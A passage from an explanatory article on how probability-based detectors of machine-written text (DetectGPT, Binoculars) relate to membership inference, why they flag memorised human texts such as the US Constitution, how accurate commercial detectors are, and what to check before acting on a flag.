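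The larger detector did much better than the smaller one on GPT-2 but worse on all three later models, as we would expect if it had learned GPT-2's habits more thoroughly. Its drop of more than 60 points between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is far larger than copied samples could plausibly cause. The sampling method also mattered. On news articles, the smaller detector caught every text that GPT-2 wrote with greedy decoding but only 6.7% of those that GPT-4 wrote with plain sampling, barely more than the 5% of human texts it flagged.

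Both detectors are still used as baselines, for example in *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for comparing detection methods. Researchers who use them this way should report results for each generator separately, because an average that includes GPT-2 makes the detectors look better than they are on current models.

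## Why probability-based detectors flag memorised human text

A probability-based detector runs a text through a language model and judges it by the probabilities the model assigns, so it needs no labelled examples and wrong labels can't mislead it. The model assigns high probability to text it has memorised as well as to text it would generate, so the detector can flag a memorised page as machine-written even though a person wrote it.

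### DetectGPT and Binoculars

The simplest probability-based detector flags any text with low perplexity. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) show how an unusual prompt defeats it. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The answer was unsurprising given the prompt, but a detector is given only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are unlikely to appear together. The perplexity was about 9, above the average for both human and machine texts in their data, so a perplexity test would have classified the answer as human.

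A better detector compares a text's probability with what one would expect for text of that kind. DetectGPT does this with altered copies. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, describe the procedure: the gap-filling model T5 replaces some of the words, and DetectGPT calculates

$$d(x)=\log P_M(x)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_M(\tilde x_j)$$

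where $P_M$ is the probability under the language model and $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_m$ are the altered copies of text $x$. Machine-written text tends to lie near a local peak in the model's probabilities, so most changes make it noticeably less probable and $d$ is large. People don't choose words to suit the model, so changes to their text usually cost less. Fast-DetectGPT saves computation by drawing the alternatives directly from a language model's token probabilities, and divides the difference by its standard deviation.

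Binoculars uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version that its developers trained further to follow instructions. Its score is

$$B(x)=\frac{-\sum_i \log q(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\sum_i\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<i})\,\log q(v\mid x_{<i})}$$

Here $q$ is the probability under the instruction-following model, $p$ is the probability under Falcon-7B, $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$, and $v$ runs through the vocabulary. The top line measures how unlikely the actual tokens were under the instruction-following model. The bottom line measures how unlikely they would have been under that model, on average, if Falcon-7B had drawn each one at random.

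Human texts average about 1 on Binoculars, which flags anything below 0.901. Machine text usually scores lower, probably because chatbots choose probable tokens more often than plain sampling does. The capybara answer scored 0.73 because its perplexity of 9 was well below the expected value of about 20. DetectGPT gave the same answer 0.14, just under its threshold of 0.17, so it classified the answer as human. In Hans and colleagues' tests, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

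### One statistic for two tasks

DetectGPT's formula is the same as that of a membership inference method that compares a text's loss with the loss on altered copies. Koike and colleagues argue that this is no coincidence. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best statistic for both tasks is

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{P_M(x)}{P_H(x)}$$

where $P_H(x)$ is the probability of the text in human writing.

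Flagging text $x$ catches a share $P_M(x)$ of the model's output and wrongly flags a share $P_H(x)$ of human writing. For a fixed false positive rate, a detector catches the most machine text by flagging the texts with the highest ratio $P_M(x)/P_H(x)$ first. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, and it holds however well or badly the model has learned.

Even a detector that knew both probabilities would make mistakes. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the lowest possible error rate when half the texts are machine-written:

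$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x),P_M(x)\}$$

A text adds to this sum if both people and the model produce it, so memorised human passages must add to it. When both produce a passage word for word, no one can tell from the words alone whether a given copy came from a person or the model.

For membership inference, the proof compares two accounts of how a training set of $N$ texts came about. In one, all $N$ are random draws from human writing. In the other, $N-1$ are random draws and somebody added $x$. The proof assumes that the model has unlimited capacity and fits its training data perfectly, so that $P_M(x)$ equals $k/N$, where $k$ is the number of copies of $x$ in the training set. Once $k$ is known, the rest of the training set follows the same distribution in both accounts, so the model holds no further evidence about $x$. Writing $q$ for $P_H(x)$, the ratio of the probabilities of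 finding $k$ copies is

$$\frac{\Pr(k\mid x\text{ added})}{\Pr(k\mid\text{all random})}=\frac{\binom{N-1}{k-1}q^{k-1}(1-q)^{N-k}}{\binom{N}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{N-k}}=\frac{k}{Nq}=\frac{P_M(x)}{P_H(x)}$$

The term $k/Nq$ is the number of copies found divided by the number expected by chance. If a text has a probability of one in 10 million, we expect 0.1 copies among a million training texts, so finding one copy gives a ratio of 10. If a licence has a probability of one in 1,000, we expect 1,000 copies, so finding 1,000 gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence that anyone added it.

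### How realistic are the assumptions?

A model that fitted its training data perfectly in this sense would give zero probability to every other text, so it could only copy. All its output would be human writing, and any detector that flagged the output would also flag the original pages. Real models, including GPT-2, compose most of what they write, so $P_M(x)$ depends on general skill at prediction as well as memorisation, and is no longer a measure of how many copies of $x$ are in the training data.

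The perfect fit would also take many passes over the data, but developers of large models often make about one. Koike and colleagues accept that other statistics may then work better for membership inference. They also derive a limit on accuracy from the difference between $P_M$ and $P_H$. Their derivation works for detection, but the same limit doesn't follow for membership inference, because the competing hypotheses there are about $k$.

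Both halves of the theorem depend on $P_H$, which nobody knows. Schnell doubts that a single such distribution exists, because a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language write differently. Practical methods therefore use a substitute. DetectGPT uses altered copies of the text, and Binoculars uses the predictions of a second model. The theorem shows what these substitutes should approximate, but not how closely they do.

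Koike and colleagues tested 15 methods on both membership inference and the detection of machine-generated text. For membership inference, they used Pythia models and five kinds of text from the Pile. For detection, they used eight kinds of text and three generators, including the largest GPT-2. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order. Among the ten methods that were best at membership inference, it was 0.78. Binoculars had the highest average score on both tasks, although its makers designed it only for detection.

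| Method | Membership, Wikipedia | Detection, news by GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.565 | 0.946 |
| Loss compared with zlib size | 0.567 | 0.558 |
| DetectGPT | 0.577 | 0.853 |
| Binoculars | 0.606 | 0.998 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.629 | 0.997 |

*AUC for the largest Pythia model (membership) and the largest GPT-2 (detection), from Koike and colleagues.*

Binoculars is almost perfect at recognising GPT-2's news articles but only slightly better than guessing at recognising Pythia's training data. The correlation therefore relates large differences in one task to small differences in the other. It shows that the methods are closely related, but it isn't direct evidence that detectors flag memorised text, because a model memorises very little of its training data. Direct evidence would require a test on passages the model has memorised.

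### An example with three pages

Suppose a detector examines three 100-token pages. One is ordinary human writing, one is machine-written, and one is a human page that the model has memorised. The detector treats all three as ordinary prose when it estimates how probable each is in human writing.

| Page | Model's probability per token | Estimate for human writing | Ratio per token | Ratio for the page |
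|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 1 in 83 million |
| Machine-written | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 5 billion |
| Memorised human | 0.80 | 0.06 | 13.3 | $3\times10^{112}$ |

*Invented figures. The probabilities are typical values, or geometric means.*

A probability-based detector can tell ordinary human text from generated text, but it rates memorised human text as far more machine-like than text a model actually generated. This is because generated text contains many word choices that were only moderately probable, while a memorised passage contains almost none.

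The estimate for human writing is wrong because it ignores the fact that people copy famous passages too. If one in every billion human pages were a copy of this one, its true probability in human writing would be $10^{-9}$. The model's probability for the whole page is $0.8^{100}$, or about $2\times10^{-10}$, so the correct ratio would be 0.2, which slightly favours a human source. The theorem therefore implies that a detector should flag only the memorised pages that the model produces more often than people do. Practical detectors go wrong because their substitutes for $P_H$ don't account for human copying.

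DetectGPT should be especially likely to flag memorised human text, because changing words in a memorised passage greatly reduces its probability. Binoculars is partly protected, because if both of its models have memorised a passage, both assign high probability to the same next words, and the denominator of the score falls along with the numerator.

### The Constitution and other famous texts

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 famous texts that language models were likely to have memorised. It flagged three.

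| Text | Perplexity | Expected perplexity | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.760 | Yes |
| "I have a dream" speech | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.810 | Yes |
| Passage from *Cosmos* | 10.9 | 16.9 | 0.845 | Yes |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.917 | No |
| Passage from Harry Potter | 13.4 | 14.7 | 0.965 | No |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 15.2 | 15.6 | 0.989 | No |

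*Six of the 11 texts. Perplexities calculated from the logarithms that Hans and colleagues report. The score is the ratio of the logarithms.*

Three in 11 is a poor estimate of how often Binoculars flags memorised text. Even for a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 6% to 61%. Fame also doesn't guarantee memorisation. The Harry Potter passage had a perplexity of 13, so the 7-billion-parameter Falcon had probably not memorised its wording. Only the Constitution, the speech and "Blowin' in the Wind" had perplexities below 10, and Binoculars flagged two of those three. It nearly flagged the song too, but didn't because the models expected very predictable text. The passage from *Cosmos* was more predictable than expected but not especially predictable, so word-for-word memorisation doesn't explain that flag well.

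Commercial detectors have made the same mistake. According to Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023), GPTZero labelled a section of the Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI", and ZeroGPT also attributed it to AI. OpenAI's classifier at the time gave an unclear result. Passages from the Bible produced similar results. These cases spread as screenshots on social media, so they don't show how often the error occurs.

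GPTZero's founder, Edward Tian, replied that developers feed the Constitution repeatedly into training data, so models learn to produce similar text, and GPTZero predicts what models are likely to generate. Hans and colleagues defend Binoculars in much the same way. They say its score predicts how likely a similar language model is to have generated the text, and a model could well generate the Constitution. They consider such flags acceptable, or even desirable, for finding plagiarism, but undesirable for removing machine-written text from a training set.

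The defence accurately describes the score, but it doesn't help a teacher, who wants to know whether a model wrote an essay, not whether one could have. A plagiarism checker would also be more useful for copied text, because it would identify the source.

### Predictable writing that nobody memorised

People can also write predictable text that no model has seen. Schnell discusses a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI assistance made the essays look more human to the detectors. The plain wording of the original essays gave them low perplexity, and memorisation played no obvious part.

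Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, attributes a similar error to leaving out $P_H$. A detector that uses only the model's probability keeps the numerator of the ratio but drops the denominator, so it counts polished prose as evidence of a machine. Smirnov measured how often detection scores rated a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one, where 50% would mean no bias. The rate was 67.5% for plain loss and 90.7% for a score based on each token's rank, but only 45.4% for Binoculars and 32.8% for Fast-DetectGPT.

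Adjusting for expected predictability therefore removes the bias against formal style in this test. Binoculars also correctly classified 99.67% of a set of essays by English learners as human. But the adjustment can still fail on memorised text, as the Constitution's score of 0.76 shows.

### Machine text mistaken for training data

Detectors can mistake memorised text for machine text, and membership inference can mistake machine text for memorised text. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested this second error with a GPT-Neo model of 2.7 billion parameters. They compared Wikipedia passages from the model's training data with human-written passages from outside it. They then replaced the outside passages with continuations that a language model generated from the first 30 tokens of each.

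| Source of the non-members | Loss | Least probable tokens, adjusted | Reference model | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.657 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo itself | 0.238 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.269 | 0.559 | 0.958 |

*AUC of four membership inference methods on Wikipedia text, from Naseh and Mireshghallah.*

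When GPT-Neo's own text was compared with its training data, the AUC of the loss-based method fell from 0.657 to 0.238. This means that in about 76% of pairs, the method rated the generated passage as more likely to be training data than the real training passage. The method that uses the least probable tokens made this mistake in almost 98% of pairs, so reversing its rankings would give an excellent detector of GPT-Neo's writing.

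The loss-based method also made errors on text from other models, though less severe ones. The reference-model method was less prone to error, and on Wikipedia its AUC stayed above 0.5 for text from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The problem also depended on the subject matter, as the loss-based method had an AUC of 0.613 for GPT-3.5's text on scientific papers.

Naseh and Mireshghallah describe the zlib score as more robust because its AUC stayed above 0.5 throughout. It is more robust in the sense that it didn't mistake generated text for training data, but its AUC of 0.958 for Llama 2's text can't be evidence that it is good at membership inference. Its AUC was only 0.623 when people had written the non-members, so most of the increase must come from differences between human and machine text.

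Koike and colleagues' explanation is that machine text is easier to compress as well as to predict, so dividing the loss by the compressed size cancels much of the difference between machine and human text. If the compression effect is stronger, the division overcorrects, and generated text looks less like training data than real outside text does. The researchers found that zlib, the method that uses this ratio, ranked tenth of 15 methods for membership inference but fourteenth for detection.

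Depending on the method, machine-written controls can therefore hide real memorisation or make a weak test look excellent.

### How well do current detectors work?

A detector's accuracy means little without its false positive rate. In 2024, Dugan and colleagues set 12 detectors to flag 5% of human texts. At that setting, Binoculars caught 79.6% of machine texts, including 99.6% of ChatGPT's and 91.9% of GPT-4's, but only 68.9% of GPT-2's. It was also much stronger than the others at very low false positive rates. Fast-DetectGPT could not get its rate below 0.88%. A decoding rule that discourages repeated words could defeat both methods. Binoculars caught 0.1% of the news articles that Mistral, an open model, wrote using random sampling and this rule.

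Tests from 2026 mostly find that detectors rarely flag human text but miss a lot of machine text. Ozaman set probability-based detectors to a 1% false positive rate on one set of Kazakh human texts. The detectors then flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human texts, but missed much of the machine text.

Pangram, a commercial detector trained on labelled examples, shows the same imbalance. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts (0.02%). It missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, and the miss rate also depended on which model rewrote the abstracts.

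Detectors miss more text from new models until their makers update them. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that, in scientific text with a lot of mathematics, Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of passages by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed. For proofs by GPT-6 Astra, the share was 10.8%. The paper's own detector caught 27.4% of these proofs at a false positive rate of 0.005%, and 64.5% after retraining on a small amount of text from the new models.

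*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) finds that the best closed general-purpose models match trained detectors overall, with false positive rates near zero on 9,687 English documents written by humans. One of them cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1.

Companies report even higher figures for their own detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects several, including 99.98% accuracy on AI text for Pangram 3.0, and 99.76% accuracy with a 0.08% false positive rate for GPTZero. Independent tests can support a low false positive rate without confirming such exact numbers. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither product flagged any of 200 human texts, but that result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 1.5%.

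These false positive rates come from ordinary abstracts, essays and web pages, so they reveal little about memorised text. If one human text in 10,000 were memorised and a detector flagged every one, its overall false positive rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, which most tests would be too small to detect. Hans and colleagues' 11 texts are directly relevant but too few to measure how often detectors flag memorised text.

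A better test would use an open model with public training data, such as OLMo 2. Researchers could run each detector on several hundred human passages that a matched comparison had shown the model had memorised, and on similar passages it hadn't. The difference between the false positive rates would measure the effect of memorisation. The result would be less certain for a commercial detector, because the passages OLMo 2 has memorised may not be the ones that affect that detector.

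### What to check before acting on a flag

Anyone who receives a flag should first search for distinctive phrases from the text, in quotation marks. If the passage is a quotation, a licence, a prayer or a standard form, the flag may reflect memorisation. They can then remove the copied parts and test the rest, if enough text remains. A copy of the passage dated before capable language models existed would show that a model didn't write those words, whatever the score. A search won't explain every false flag, because plain or formal writing can also look predictable.

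The meaning of a detector's label also needs checking. Schnell points out that a figure such as "98% AI" may be a probability, an estimated share of AI-written sentences or a rescaled score. Products also differ in what they count as AI-assisted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose tenfold when the researchers included "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence. A low published false positive rate for the "AI" label therefore doesn't apply to the "mixed" label.

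The user should then find out whether anyone has measured the false positive rate on similar texts in the same language and of about the same length. As with rare failures in red teaming, a flag is also less likely to be correct when few texts in the group are machine-written. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct, but if 1% are, only about 16% of its flags are correct.

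A second detector provides less confirmation than it seems to, because detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 human essays. If their errors had been independent, one would expect no more than about three unanimous flags.

Drafts, notes, a document's editing history and the writer's own explanation of the argument are better evidence than a detector's result. Ars Technica mentions a student who used the editing history of a Google document to help defend against an accusation that relied on detectors. The honour board found no evidence of cheating, but the student had panic attacks while preparing the case. It is therefore fairer to ask for such material informally before making an accusation.
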